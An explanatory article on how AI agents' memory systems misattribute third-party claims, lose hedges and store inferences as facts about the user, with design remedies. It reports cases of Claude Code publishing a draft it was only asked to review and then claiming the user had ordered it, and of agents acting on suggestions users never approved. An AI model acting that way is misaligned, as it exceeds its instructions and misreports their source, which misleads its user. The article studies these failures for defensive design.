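# Keeping third-party claims from becoming facts an AI agent holds about its user

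## What an agent remembers about its user, and how other people's claims get in

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for someone, such as searching a mailbox, drafting a reply or booking a table. Many assistants now keep a memory, a store of short statements that persists from one conversation to the next. The person the agent serves is the *user*, and the part of the memory that describes that person is the *user profile*. It might hold the user's home town, job, diet and relatives, which saves the user from repeating them. Ellis explains in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (2026) that once Google's assistant Gemini has a note that someone is vegetarian, it suggests only recipes without meat.

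Users supply some of these statements themselves, in conversation. Others come from text that somebody else wrote, since agents now also read email, shared documents and web pages. The people and organisations behind that text are *third parties*, meaning anyone other than the user and the agent. Their text contains many *claims*, statements that may be true or false. Some of these claims are about the user, and many are about other people. This causes trouble because the agent can write a third party's claim into the user profile as though the user had said it, or as though it were established.

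### From reading to acting

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, reduce the machinery of memory to three operations. A memory system writes the history of past interactions, H, into a lasting store, M. When a new request comes in, the system retrieves a small part of that store, M̃. The agent then picks an action, a, with that part in view:

H → M → M̃ → a

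The first arrow covers several steps, and most of the trouble with third-party claims starts there. The agent reads a conversation, an email or a file, and a language model extracts the statements that seem worth keeping. It then rewrites them as short, self-contained sentences and reconciles them with what the store already holds, a step called *consolidation*. The system then saves the result. Ellis came across a harmless case of this rewriting. She told Gemini in Afrikaans that she had two cats, and her memory summary recorded the fact in English, in a model's words instead of her own.

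Chen and colleagues describe three widely used designs for agent memory. Mem0 extracts the important facts from each new interaction, compares them with similar entries already in the store, and adds, updates or deletes entries. A-Mem keeps linked notes with keywords, tags and a description of context, and revises related notes when a new one arrives. LangMem extracts facts, events and procedures, and consolidates them in the background. In all three, each memory is a piece of content about the user, and none explicitly tracks who introduced a statement or whether anyone agreed to it.

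At first, ChatGPT wrote "saved memories" only during a conversation and after a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025 OpenAI added what it calls dreaming, in which the model reviews the chat history in the background and curates memories from it without a request. The difference matters to builders because under the older method the user had usually just made the claim and asked the system to keep it, while a background process selects from any text it can access.

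Retrieval and action come later, sometimes months later. Software searches the store for entries relevant to the new request and puts a few of them into the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. Chen and colleagues allowed the retrieval-based systems in their tests five entries per request. The model that answers may therefore see only one sentence about the user, not the original email. If that sentence has lost its source, the model can't recover it from the rest of the prompt. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) makes the same point about agents that work through many steps, where later steps rely on the stored memory and cannot rederive or correct a conclusion without its source.

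### What current products read

Google's Personal Intelligence, which links Gemini to the user's other Google services, is a good case to study because Google has published both how it works and where it goes wrong. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced the feature on 14 January 2026 for paying subscribers in the United States, with connections to Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search that are off until the user turns them on.

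The list has since grown. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* includes Calendar, Drive, Docs, Chat, Meet, Maps, Contacts and Wallet, and the Wallet data can include details of linked financial accounts. On 23 November 2026, Stein announced in *A more tailored Google Search that's uniquely yours* that Personal Intelligence in AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search, could also draw on Wallet, Drive and the Gemini app. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory can use sources including past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, the user's library of files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region.

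According to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Gemini 3 can process a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, and a user's accumulated data, such as mail and photos, often exceeds that by orders of magnitude. So the system searches the data, then selects and condenses what it needs, a technique Google calls "context packing". When a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on a coming trip, Gemini looks up the trip in recent email, then checks past restaurant reservations to work out what the user likes. The hotel wrote the email about the trip and restaurants wrote the reservation emails, so the user may have written none of the evidence about their own tastes.

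The system keeps some of what it draws from this material after it answers. Google uses the connected data to create "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world". From photos it infers interests, relationships and places visited, partly by matching the user's face with locations and times. For this matching, Google has required users to pick out their own face in Photos during setup. That step identifies the user in pictures, but nobody can label every "I" and "she" in an inbox the same way.

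Since November 2026, users have been able to inspect what Gemini remembers about them. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, describes a page that sorts these memories into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, with editing tools and a history of changes. Ellis found that the summary could cover the user's home and health, and that it drew on connected apps as well as chats. Users can also import memories and chat history from other AI apps, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. Another company's system has already consolidated these imported memories.

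In his launch announcement, Woodward warned that hundreds of photos of the user at a golf course might lead Gemini to assume that the user loves golf, when in fact "you don't love golf, but you love your son". He suggests telling Gemini so. Venkatachary gives a longer list of known faults, with examples but without saying how often each occurs. Gemini may take a mother for a grandmother, or a sibling for a friend. It may treat a receipt as proof that the user kept the purchase, and recommend the sequel to a book the user returned the next day. It may also miss a correction, and suggest a steakhouse a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak.

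### Four mistakes

These faults all leave wrong things in the user's profile, but they have different causes and need different repairs. A few terms help to separate them. The *speaker* is whoever makes a claim, and the *subject* is whoever the claim is about. A *hedge* is wording that marks doubt or second-hand knowledge, such as "probably" or "I was told". An *inference* is a conclusion the agent drew that nobody stated. *Provenance* is the record of a stored statement's source and history, such as which email it came from, the date, and how it has been rewritten since.

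A *speaker error* records a claim as made by someone who did not make it. The true speaker can be the agent itself. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an assistant proposes to decline all future cold sales pitches without asking, and the user moves on without replying. The memory system stores the proposal as a standing preference. Weeks later, the agent turns down a pitch because of this preference, which the user never agreed to. In one configuration that Chen and colleagues tested, the Qwen model with Mem0, the agent carried out 26% of the proposals that users had ignored. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) warn in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* that a system that cannot tell its own output from the user's words will treat its own mistakes as facts the user supplied.

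A *subject error* is a separate failure, in which the agent records a claim as being about the wrong person. It can happen even when the agent knows who was speaking. Venkatachary reports that in testing the model attributed family members' interests to the user, and he names shared household accounts and purchases for other people as causes. In his example, Gemini finds a receipt for heavy metal tickets and starts suggesting nearby concerts, though the tickets were a birthday present for the user's brother. The agent made two errors here, because it inferred a musical taste that wasn't stated on the receipt and then attributed that taste to the wrong person. Real cases often mix errors like this, and fixing only one cause leaves the other in place.

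The third mistake, *lost doubt*, can happen even when the agent gets the speaker and the subject right. The agent drops the hedge, or the "according to" that marked the claim as second-hand, and a suspicion becomes a flat assertion. *Manufactured Confidence* describes memory products that turn hearsay into confident facts in this way. The error is hard to spot because the stored sentence is fluent, concerns the right person, and differs from the original by only a word or two.

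The golf course example is an *inference stored as a statement*. The photos suggest only that the user is often at a golf course, but the agent recorded that the user loves golf, which nobody had said. Inferences can be correct, and an agent that drew none would be of little use. The mistake is storing an inference without marking it as one. If the entry reads "loves golf", the user who finds it cannot tell whether they once said so, a friend did, or a model guessed it from photos.

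All four can end in *wrongful promotion*, in which the agent stores a third party's claim, or an inference of its own, as a plain fact about the user without adequate grounds. *Admission* is the decision whether a claim may enter the profile, and in what form. Adequate grounds for admission depend on more than whether the claim is true. "Her former employer says she was dismissed" can be an accurate record even if the employer is lying, because it reports only that the employer said it, but "She was dismissed" would be false in that case.

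### Source monitoring in people

Psychologists distinguish remembering something from remembering where it came from. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out a framework for how people judge the origin of their memories. In this framework, a memory normally carries no label of its source. People infer the source from the memory's qualities, as Johnson and Mitchell explain in an encyclopedia entry, also titled *Source Monitoring*. A memory rich in sights, sounds and places feels like something that happened, while one with many traces of deliberate thinking feels like something imagined. People mostly make these judgements quickly, but take more care when a mistake would be costly. One of the experiments behind the framework resembles the fourth mistake above. In 1973, Johnson, Bransford and Solomon had people listen to sentences such as "The man dropped the delicate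 glass pitcher on the floor". Many later remembered hearing that the man *broke* the pitcher. They had inferred this while listening and then remembered it as part of the sentence.

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) applies the comparison to agents with lasting memory and adds the "sleeper effect", in which a claim from an unreliable source keeps influencing people after they have forgotten that the source was unreliable. The comparison is limited because human memories have no source labels, so people have to infer where a claim came from. An email arrives with a sender and date, and an agent loses that label only if the software discards it, which a programmer can prevent. Without the label, the agent is worse off than a person, because a stored line such as "user is vegetarian" has no sights or sounds from which to infer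 its source.

Keeping the sender's name is still not enough, because the sender of a message often isn't the person who made the claims in it.

### Five items in Maya Okafor's account

Maya Okafor, an invented user, has an agent that reads her chats, her email and the web. It receives five items, each containing one claim that it might store. Coeliac disease, mentioned in item (d), is an immune reaction to gluten, a protein in wheat, barley and rye.

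| Item | What the agent reads | Speaker | Subject | Right record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Maya says in chat that she is moving to Leeds in May | Maya | Maya | Maya said that she is moving to Leeds in May. |
| (b) | A letting agency forwards a former landlord's note: "I believe she left owing two months' rent" | The former landlord | Maya | A former landlord believes that Maya left owing two months' rent; a letting agency forwarded the note, and nobody has confirmed it. |
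| (c) | Maya's own email quotes her brother Tunde: "I've gone vegetarian" | Tunde | Tunde | Maya's brother Tunde said, as Maya quotes him, that he has gone vegetarian. |
| (d) | A clinic writes that Maya's test showed coeliac disease | The clinic | Maya | A clinic wrote that Maya's test showed coeliac disease. |
| (e) | A web page reports the fraud conviction of a different Maya Okafor | The page's publisher | The other Maya Okafor | No entry in the user profile. |

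An agent can easily record these items wrongly. "Maya owes two months' rent" leaves out the landlord's doubt, and if the agent names the letting agency as the speaker, the accusation also seems to come from a more neutral party. Item (c) is in an email Maya sent and contains the word "I", so an agent that overlooks the quotation marks makes both a speaker error and a subject error and records that Maya is vegetarian. An agent might well store "Maya eats gluten-free" from the clinic's letter, which is a sensible guess, but she may have only just opened the letter. Even if the web page is entirely accurate, the agent could attribute someone else's criminal record to Maya. It can also misrecord her own statement. If it stores "Maya lives in Leeds" in March, it turns a plan into a completed move, much as Gemini does with receipts.

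A simple rule that trusts everything from the user's own account and refuses the rest would record Maya's brother's diet as her own and discard her diagnosis, though it would keep out the landlord's suspicion and the stranger's conviction.

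## Working out who is speaking and who is being described

One email can contain the words of several people, so an agent that attributes the whole message to a single source will misattribute some of the claims in it, however reliable that source is. The agent has to work on smaller pieces of text and identify the speaker and the subject of each claim separately.

### A reading procedure

The work divides into four steps, each of which relies on the one before.

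1. Identify the channel through which the text arrived, such as the user's chat with the agent, the user's sent mail, an incoming email, a shared file or a web page.
2. Split the text into layers. A layer is a stretch of text with one author and one audience, so a quotation or a forwarded message starts a new layer.
3. Work out whom "I", "you" and labels such as "user" refer to, using the author and audience of the layer in which they occur.
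4. For each claim, name the speaker and the subject separately. If the text does not settle one of them, leave it open.

The software that fetches a text can reliably record its channel, so no model has to guess it. But a user can ask in chat for the agent to remember something stated elsewhere. *SAFE-Mem* (2026), a design for agent memory, includes a prompt for checking whether the user's own message states the thing to keep. "Remember the settings in the attached file" is labeled "referential" because the message doesn't say what the settings are. "I liked the dark mode suggestion. Please save that" counts as the user's own statement, although the idea came from elsewhere. If Maya tells her agent to remember what the clinic wrote, the clinic is still the speaker. An extraction instruction in *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) similarly separates the user's statements from the assistant's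 suggestions, tool observations and third-party reports.

Sent mail needs extra care because agents now draft replies. A message from Maya's account may contain sentences that her agent wrote and she approved at a glance. Knowing that the message came from her account isn't enough to tell those sentences from the ones she typed.

Email programs help somewhat with layers. Two header fields in the email standard RFC 5322, "References" and "In-Reply-To", link a reply to earlier messages, and *A Method to Discover Digital Collaborative Conversations in Business Collaborations* (2019) explains how software can assemble threads from them. The links are unreliable. According to *Searching Personal Collections* (2024), mail programs implemented "In-Reply-To" in competing ways, and developers had to reverse-engineer the variants. Researchers also tried to recover threads by comparing the quoted text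 in one message with the original in another.

Headers describe whole messages, though, and forwarded text often sits inside the body of a new message, so software has to separate it. The system in *A New Email Retrieval Ranking Approach* (2010) did this whenever an email was received, sent or saved. It removed prefixes such as "Re:" and "Fwd:" from the subject and split the body into the new text and each quotation, which turned one sample email into three documents.

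Software may recognise a quotation but miss the line that names the person quoted. In *Multilingual Email Zoning*, Jardim, Rei and Almeida (2021) trained a system on English mailing-list messages to label each line of an email by its function, then tested it on 625 messages in Portuguese, Spanish and French. It found 99% of the quoted lines in all three languages, but only 58% to 78% of inline headers, such as the sender and date lines copied into a forwarded message, and 55% to 97% of quotation markers, such as "On Tuesday Ana wrote". These headers and markers name the speaker, but they made up less than 6% of the text, so the system could miss nearly half the quotation markers in Portuguese and still label 91% of all lines correctly. Current language models may well do better than a system from 2021, but anyone testing one should measure its accuracy on these lines separately.

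The subject is easiest to identify when the text names one. In *HabitusMem* (2026), a test of memory for changing preferences, a simulated user bought jasmine tea and explained that it was a birthday present for a sister who loves it. The test had ten such gifts, on ten topics, and both of the memory writers it compared recorded every one as a gift for the sister. This result is encouraging, but the task was easy because the user said whom the gift was for. In Google's example of the heavy metal tickets, nothing on the receipt mentioned the brother, so even careful reading could not have identified him. The agent should have left open whose taste the tickets reflected. Even a full name does not always identify the subject, as the conviction in item (e) shows. Confusion between namesakes is mainly a retrieval problem, which a later section covers.

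### Tunde's diet and the landlord's note

Suppose Maya's email in item (c) goes to her friend Ben, who is booking a restaurant, and reads: "Could you change Saturday's order? Tunde has just texted me: 'I've gone vegetarian.' I still want the steak."

The message is in Maya's sent mail, and we assume she typed it herself. It has two layers. Maya wrote the outer layer to Ben, and Tunde wrote the inner layer, the three words between the inner quotation marks, to Maya. In the outer layer "I" is Maya and "you" is Ben, while in the inner layer "I" is Tunde.

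The email therefore contains these claims:

- Tunde has gone vegetarian. The speaker is Tunde and the subject is Tunde.
- Tunde said that he has gone vegetarian. The speaker is Maya and the subject is Tunde.
- Maya still wants the steak. The speaker is Maya and the subject is Maya.

A quotation always yields a pair of claims like the first two, because whoever quotes someone also claims that the person said it. Maya vouches that her brother said these words, but she has no special knowledge of whether he will stick to his diet. Her agent has the words only through her, so the right record includes "as Maya quotes him". If she had written "Tunde says he's gone vegetarian", "he" would have referred to Tunde without quotation marks, but the two claims would be the same.

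An agent that ignored the layers would attribute both "I've gone vegetarian" and "I still want the steak" to the same person. During consolidation, it might treat them as a contradiction and delete one, perhaps the only preference in the email that was Maya's.

Item (b) gets harder if the landlord's note quotes someone else. Suppose the letting agency writes to Maya under the subject line "Reference for Maya Okafor" and includes the landlord's note below. The landlord has pasted two sentences from a bookkeeper into the note.

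| Author and audience | Text | "I" | "You" | "She" or "her" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency, to Maya | "Please see below. Could you comment?" | – | Maya | – |
| The landlord, to the agency | "I believe she left owing two months' rent. My bookkeeper wrote in June:" | The landlord | – | Maya |
| The bookkeeper, to the landlord | "You are two months short on Flat 3. I have chased her twice." | The bookkeeper | The landlord | The tenant of Flat 3 |

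The agent should work inwards from the outermost layer, because each layer helps identify the people in the next. The email header identifies the agency. The lines copied above the forwarded note identify the landlord, if the mail program kept them. Only the landlord's phrase "my bookkeeper" identifies the last author.

The table also shows that an agent will make mistakes if it always takes "you" to mean its own user. It will read the bookkeeper's sentence as telling Maya that she is two months short, when the bookkeeper is telling the landlord that rent has not come in. "Her" refers to Maya only if Maya was the tenant of Flat 3 in June. The landlord implies that she was by placing the quotation where it is, but nothing else in the thread establishes it.

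So the agency has passed the note on without claiming anything about Maya. The landlord believes that she left owing rent, and quotes the bookkeeper as writing that the tenant of Flat 3 was behind. The record given for item (b) in the last section is still correct, including that nobody has confirmed the debt. The bookkeeper's line does not confirm it, because the bookkeeper neither names Maya nor says what she owed when she left.

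### What "user" means inside a quoted chat log

People also pass on their conversations with assistants, and agents share such conversations with one another. These logs often contain no names, only the labels "user" and "assistant". Like "I" and "you", these labels refer to different speakers depending on whose conversation it was.

Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Is it my preference?*, express this as a function that maps a role label to a person or an agent:

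ρ : R → S

Here R is the set of labels that occur in the text, and S is the set of people and agents they could refer to. Let ω(a) be the user whom agent *a* serves. In that agent's own conversations the function gives

ρ(user) = ω(a) and ρ(assistant) = a

In a log copied from a different agent, *b*, the same labels give

ρ(user) = ω(b) and ρ(assistant) = b

Suppose Maya's colleague Sam sends her a chat with his own assistant, in which the user asks for aisle seats on every flight. Maya's agent is *a* and Sam's is *b*. To read the log correctly, *a* must first establish that the log records a conversation with *b*, and then look up whom *b* serves, which is ω(b), or Sam. If *a* keeps the word "user" but loses Sam's explanation of what he is sending, it applies the default, ω(a), and records in Maya's profile that she likes aisle seats. The word "user" is like a local variable in a program,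 whose name can have one value inside a function and another outside it.

Memory systems make this mistake very often, at least in the conditions that Bu and colleagues set up. They gave three systems posts that contained quoted conversations, and every post correctly named its publisher. Each system had to label each memory entry, as it wrote it, as belonging to "my owner" or to "other". The preferences at issue all belonged to the publisher's user, so the right label was always "other". Mem0 assigned 92.4% of these entries to its own user, and A-Mem and Hindsight assigned 100%.

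Knowing a document's source does not settle whose preference it contains. About 16% of A-Mem's stored entries named the publisher and, in the same sentence, attributed the preference to the agent's own user. The labelling result also rules out the explanation that the systems understood the conversation but summarised it carelessly, because they gave the wrong answer even when asked directly. A better record format would therefore have stored the same mistake.

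Bu and colleagues wrote the posts to provoke this confusion, so their percentages don't show how often it happens in ordinary mail. People can also find it hard to tell whose preference a text describes. When two annotators independently judged 200 items, they agreed on 88.5%.

A plain explanation of who is speaking helps a good deal. In a further test, Bu and colleagues had the software put a note before each post. The note named the agent's user and the publisher, and explained that any "user" mentioned in the post came from the publisher's conversations. The agents then did tasks with ten options each. Across five memory systems, the average share of choices that followed the stranger's preference fell from 94% to 32%. For A-Mem it fell to 6%, about what chance would produce, but for MemOS it was still 57%. Software can fill in such a note from details it already has, so builders have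 little reason to leave it out. Because some errors remain, they also need to check the stored result.

### Whether a model recognises its own words

A model can lose track of who wrote what even in the agent's own conversation, where "user" does mean its user. Dwyer (2026) reports in *Claude mixes up who said what* that Anthropic's model Claude sometimes sends itself a message and then takes it for the user's. An earlier post, *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, describes a case from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Dwyer had asked it for the five worst errors in a draft article. Claude found five typos, wrote that they were all intentional and that it should publish the draft, and then published it. When Dwyer asked what had happened, Claude replied that Dwyer had sent the instruction. Young saw something similar while Claude Code was monitoring training runs in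 a loop. It wrote itself messages with a prefix that marks a human's turn, and changed its behaviour to comply with them. These are anecdotes, so they don't show how often this happens.

In July 2026, Ranjan and colleagues measured how well six open models could distinguish words they had been given from words they had generated. They used a task from human memory research that involves pairs of related words. In some trials, the model received both words and had to copy the second. In others, it received only the first and had to supply the second itself. In both cases, it then had to judge whether the second word had been given to it or was its own, and rate its confidence.

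When asked straight away, the models recognised their own words every time. They did less well on supplied words, mostly because they sometimes copied the word incorrectly. Ranjan and colleagues then added a delay by having the models work through a block of 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about source. The pairs stayed in the conversation throughout. The delay reversed the result, and without feedback the models correctly identified the source of 76.3% of the supplied words but only 38.5% of their own.

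The 76.3% overstates how well the models did. Most of them scored near zero on a measure that separates real discrimination from a habit of giving one answer, so they were largely answering "external" whatever the truth. Llama 3.3 70B was a clear exception. Feedback after each answer brought the two averages together at about 57%, but it also led one of the smaller models, Gemma 3 12B, to reverse its answers systematically. After the delay, the models were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so their confidence did not help identify errors.

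In a user profile, bias in this direction is the harmful kind because it turns the assistant's suggestions into the user's wishes. But the 38.5% should not serve as an estimate for any current product, because the six models come from only two families and are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the test material, single words from a list, is artificial. Ranjan and colleagues also leave open whether the result extends to retrieved documents and tool output.

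In October, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 25 open-weight models, several of them recent, for *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* They placed the same text in a conversation as the assistant's message, the user's message or a system message, which normally holds the operator's instructions, and changed only the role marking. In 13 models, the internal representation of the assistant's message was distinct from the other two. Seven of those 13 could also recognise the message as their own when asked. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the rest. The other 12 models showed neither the distinct representation nor the recognition.

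Recognition seems to depend on the internal mark. When Li and colleagues edited a few of the directions that carry the mark in six models, the rate at which those models claimed their own messages fell to 7% or less. The edited models could still do arithmetic and report what a message contained. The mark had almost no correlation with scores on a test of graduate-level science, so general ability is a poor guide to which models have it, and a builder has to test the particular model.

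A memory system needs a model to do more than recognise its own words. Qwen3.8-27B did well at that, but it predicted the next word almost identically whether a text was in a user message or a system message. Recognising its own words may therefore do little to help a model tell the user from everyone else. Li and colleagues did not test emails or documents, so it is still unclear how models represent a third party's text. Software can avoid much of the difficulty by saving the author of each turn as it arrives, so that no model has to work it out afterwards.

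### Voices in a meeting

The speaker names in a meeting transcript are usually a program's guesses, because recorded speech doesn't come with a named author that software can save. The program first splits the audio by voice, then compares each voice with stored samples to check for a known speaker. A mistake in either step can attribute a promise such as "I'll send the contract by Friday" to someone who never made it.

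Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, tested eight systems on 129 office meetings, about 13 hours of audio with 12 different speakers. They wanted to know whether a system could keep one identity for each person across all the recordings, as a lasting memory requires. Their measure is an error rate over attributed words:

error = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words spoken. S, D and I count the words that the transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, once each speaker label has been matched as well as possible to a real person. A correctly transcribed word still counts as an error if it is attributed to the wrong person. The usual version of the measure matches labels to people separately for each recording, so a system isn't penalized if "Speaker 1" is Ana on Monday and Ben on Tuesday. Vispute and colleagues used the same matching for the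 whole collection.

The second set of recordings came from dinner parties in people's homes, cut into pieces of about five minutes. On these, the system built on ElevenLabs transcripts had an error rate of 44% when labels could start afresh with each piece, and 74% when labels had to stay the same across pieces. In the clean recordings of the office meetings, the systems split the 12 real speakers into 14 to 75 identities. With added noise, one system produced 124.

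Splitting one person into several identities scatters their history, so the agent will forget things. Merging two people is worse for a profile, because it attributes one person's preferences and promises to the other, and counting identities does not detect it. Overlapping speech makes both errors more likely. In a smaller test on 20 meetings, Vispute and colleagues included overlapping speech in the voice samples their system used for identification. The error rate with fixed identities rose from 41% to 68%, while the rate within single recordings barely moved. A transcript can therefore look as good as before even though many more of its names are wrong. The team's own system had the lowest average error of the eight. They did not measure how many commitments were attributed to the wrong person.

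Some newer models take in the audio directly and answer questions about it. *HEAR Who Said What* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 such models use the voices or just guess from the words. For part of the test, each clip had a second version with one sentence in another participant's voice, which changed the right answer but not the transcript. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.2% on questions about which remarks came from the same person, but 47.6% when it had to be right on both versions of a clip. Most of the open models were close to chance even on the simpler task of matching a sentence to a voice.

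Gemini's drop suggests that it relied partly on who was likely to say something. That works well until someone in a meeting speaks out of character, such as a manager volunteering to take the minutes, and such remarks are often the ones worth remembering. Training can reduce this weakness. Lee and colleagues used many examples with swapped voices to train an open model to write a transcript with speaker tags before answering, and its score on the paired identity questions rose from 8.6% to 70.8%.

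### One account, several people

The role function has so far treated ω(a) as one person, but in a household that shares a speaker or a login, it may be several. *VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one person sets a ten-minute timer for the pasta and another sets a thirty-minute timer for the laundry. When someone then asks how long is left on "my timer", the assistant cannot answer without knowing who is asking.

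Wang and colleagues tested nine speech models on more than 32 hours of audio in English and Chinese. One voice confided something to the model, and later either the same voice or a different one asked about it. The model was supposed to reveal the information only to the person who had confided it. Most of the open models made the right decision about half the time, which is no better than chance. The test measures what a model reveals, which the section on privacy covers, but a model that cannot tell two voices apart when it answers is also unlikely to label them correctly when it writes to memory.

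Typed text gives the agent even less evidence of who is speaking. If Maya's flatmate uses her laptop to ask for nut-free recipes, the channel is Maya's chat, the text has a single layer, and "I" refers to whoever is typing. The agent can follow every step of the procedure correctly and still record someone else's allergy as Maya's. Separate logins prevent most of these errors. Without them, the agent knows only that somebody using Maya's account made the statement, and for something as serious as an allergy it should ask whom it applies to.

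When people share an agent at work, a statement can be attributed to the right speaker and still cause problems. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied two shared agents, one that answers questions using hospital databases and one in a Slack-like workspace. In their leading example, a user explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, and the agent stores this. Later, a colleague asks about last year, meaning the calendar year, and receives a wrong figure with no sign that it is wrong.

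Yang and colleagues tested three kinds of personal convention, covering what a term means, how to process data (such as rounding costs to whole numbers) and how to carry out a task. They chose later requests that the agent had handled correctly without the stored convention. With the convention in shared memory, the results changed in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the dataset. The team picked the conventions by hand because they could cause errors, and ran every test on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The results show that ordinary, honest use can produce the fault, but not how common it is in offices. Benchmarks for memory in group conversations, covered in the section on testing, take a different approach to the same problem.

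Yang and colleagues also tried having a language model remove personal preferences and conventions from each interaction before it was stored. The rate fell from 57% to 6% in the workspace, but only from 71% to 33% on one of the hospital datasets. The hospital agent also stores program code for reuse, and cleaning the text works less well when a convention can survive in the code.

Applying the same cleaning to a personal profile would delete much of the information the profile is meant to keep. "Last year means the past 12 months" is worth remembering about the person who said it, as long as the entry names that person and the agent does not apply it to anyone else.

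## Deciding what may enter the user's profile

Even if an agent correctly interprets the landlord's note as a landlord's belief that Maya left owing rent, it still has to decide whether to store that claim and how to word it. It can store the claim as a fact ("Maya owes two months' rent"), store it as an attributed claim ("a former landlord believes that Maya left owing two months' rent"), ask Maya about it, or store nothing.

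An attributed claim is the easiest of these to get right, because it is accurate as long as the speaker said it. It can still do harm if the attribution is later lost or if the agent repeats the claim to someone. Asking takes up the user's attention, and a mailbox contains so many claims that a user asked about each one would soon approve them without reading them. Storing nothing has no immediate drawback, but it can cause considerable harm later if the claim was a diagnosis.

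### "Says" and "controls"

Computer security has had a notation for this kind of decision since the early 1990s. In *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (1993), Abadi, Burrows and colleagues wanted to work out when a computer should obey a request that reaches it over a network, perhaps through several other machines. They call anything that can make a statement a *principal*, which includes people, machines and channels such as a keyboard or an encrypted connection. Two of their expressions are enough for most admission decisions:

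- **A says s** means that principal A has made the statement s.
- **A controls s** is short for "(A says s) implies s".

The system cannot conclude s from "A says s" alone. It also needs "A controls s", which records that it trusts A on s, though not necessarily on other statements. A file server keeps a list for each file of who controls "this file should be deleted", and an agent could keep a similar list for each kind of statement in a profile.

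The agent has no direct access to Maya, only to text that arrives through some channel. The notation covers this with a third relation, "speaks for". If K speaks for A, then anything K says counts as said by A. Let K be the chat window in Maya's account and p the statement that she plans to move to Leeds in May. The agent can then reason as follows:

1. K says p, because the text arrived there.
2. K speaks for Maya.
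3. Therefore Maya says p.
4. Maya controls p.
5. Therefore p.

Steps 2 and 4 are the builder's assumptions, and step 4 is the admission policy itself. Step 2 is false when Maya's flatmate borrows her laptop, and doubtful for sent mail that her agent drafted.

A second-hand claim, written "B quoting A says s", means that B says that A says s. To accept s, the agent must trust B about what A said and also trust A about s. In the landlord's case, the agency probably forwarded the note faithfully, but the landlord's word isn't enough to establish that the debt exists.

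The logic was designed to grant permissions, so it fits profiles imperfectly. Control is all or nothing, so the logic can't represent partial trust. Abadi and colleagues also leave out timestamps and lifetimes, so a plan for May doesn't expire in June. And in their system people "say" every logical consequence of what they say. If Maya says that she always pays on the first of the month, and that March had a first, then in the logic she also "says" that she paid on 1 March. She never told her agent that, so it would be a poor entry in a record of what she said. In his later lecture slides, *Calculi for Access Control*, Abadi mentions an alternative that is safer for a profile, which treats "says" purely as a matter of the words, with no special rules attached.

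### Who controls what in the five items

| Item | Speaker and claim | Does the speaker control it? | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Maya: she is moving to Leeds in May | Yes, it is her plan | Store as a fact, worded as a plan |
| (b) | The landlord, quoted by the agency: a belief that Maya left owing rent | The belief, yes; the debt, no | Store as an attributed claim, or not at all |
| (c) | Tunde, quoted by Maya: he has gone vegetarian | Yes, it is his diet | Store as an attributed claim about Tunde |
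| (d) | The clinic: Maya's test showed coeliac disease | Yes, for what its test showed | Store as an attributed claim, then ask Maya about her meals |
| (e) | The page's publisher: another Maya Okafor's conviction | Irrelevant, because the subject is someone else | Do not store |

An agent has more reason to trust the clinic's claim about Maya than the landlord's, though the two look alike to software because both are unwelcome claims from third parties that reached her by email. The clinic ran the test, so anyone who wanted to know the result would ask the clinic. The landlord may have good records too, but is in a dispute over money and gains if other people believe the claim. The landlord also wrote "I believe", so even an agent that trusted the whole note would learn only what the landlord believes.

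The clinic's control covers only the test result, not what Maya eats, so "Maya eats gluten-free" doesn't follow from the letter. The letter might also be fake, since anybody can sign an email with a clinic's name, and laboratories occasionally mix up samples. These are good reasons to keep "a clinic wrote" in the entry even when the policy trusts clinics.

Abadi and colleagues also allow a joint signature, where a system trusts two principals together on a statement but neither alone. An agent could reasonably store the debt as a fact if the landlord and Maya both said she owed it. The bookkeeper's line can't serve as the second signature, because it reached the agent only through the landlord.

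Users have the final say on their preferences and plans, but not on every fact about themselves. No one is better placed than Maya to know whether she likes aisle seats. But her statement that she owes nothing carries no more weight than the landlord's statement that she does, and she could misremember a test result. If she says her coeliac test was negative and the clinic's letter gives a positive result, the agent should keep both statements, record the source of each, and point out the conflict, rather than overwrite the letter's result because she spoke last.

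The controls on a claim can also depend on how the agent will use it. In an example from *When Memory Becomes Authority*, a calendar can show that an afternoon is free, but not that the user intends to book it. The paper sorts stored claims into "authorized", "attested" and "unendorsed". An attested claim, like those in the clinic's letter, records what a trusted source asserted but doesn't show what the user wants.

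### A strict rule and a looser one

The strictest workable rule admits only what the user said. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) includes such a rule in its instructions for labelling synthetic conversations in a memory benchmark. Entries of the type "user_profile" or "fact" can come only from a user's turn, not from the assistant's output, search results or data returned by tools. An assistant's paraphrase doesn't count as the user's statement unless the user clearly confirms it.

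Every lasting entry except a record of an event must also pass four tests. The turn must explicitly state or confirm the information, the entry must concern the right subject, remembering it must be likely to change a later answer or decision, and the agent must be unable to look it up easily. The instructions also warn against small unsupported inferences. One purchase doesn't prove a lasting preference, and the question "Is my shoe broken?" doesn't establish that it is. If the user suspects a battery fault and an engineer later confirms it, the entry for the earlier turn still records a suspicion.

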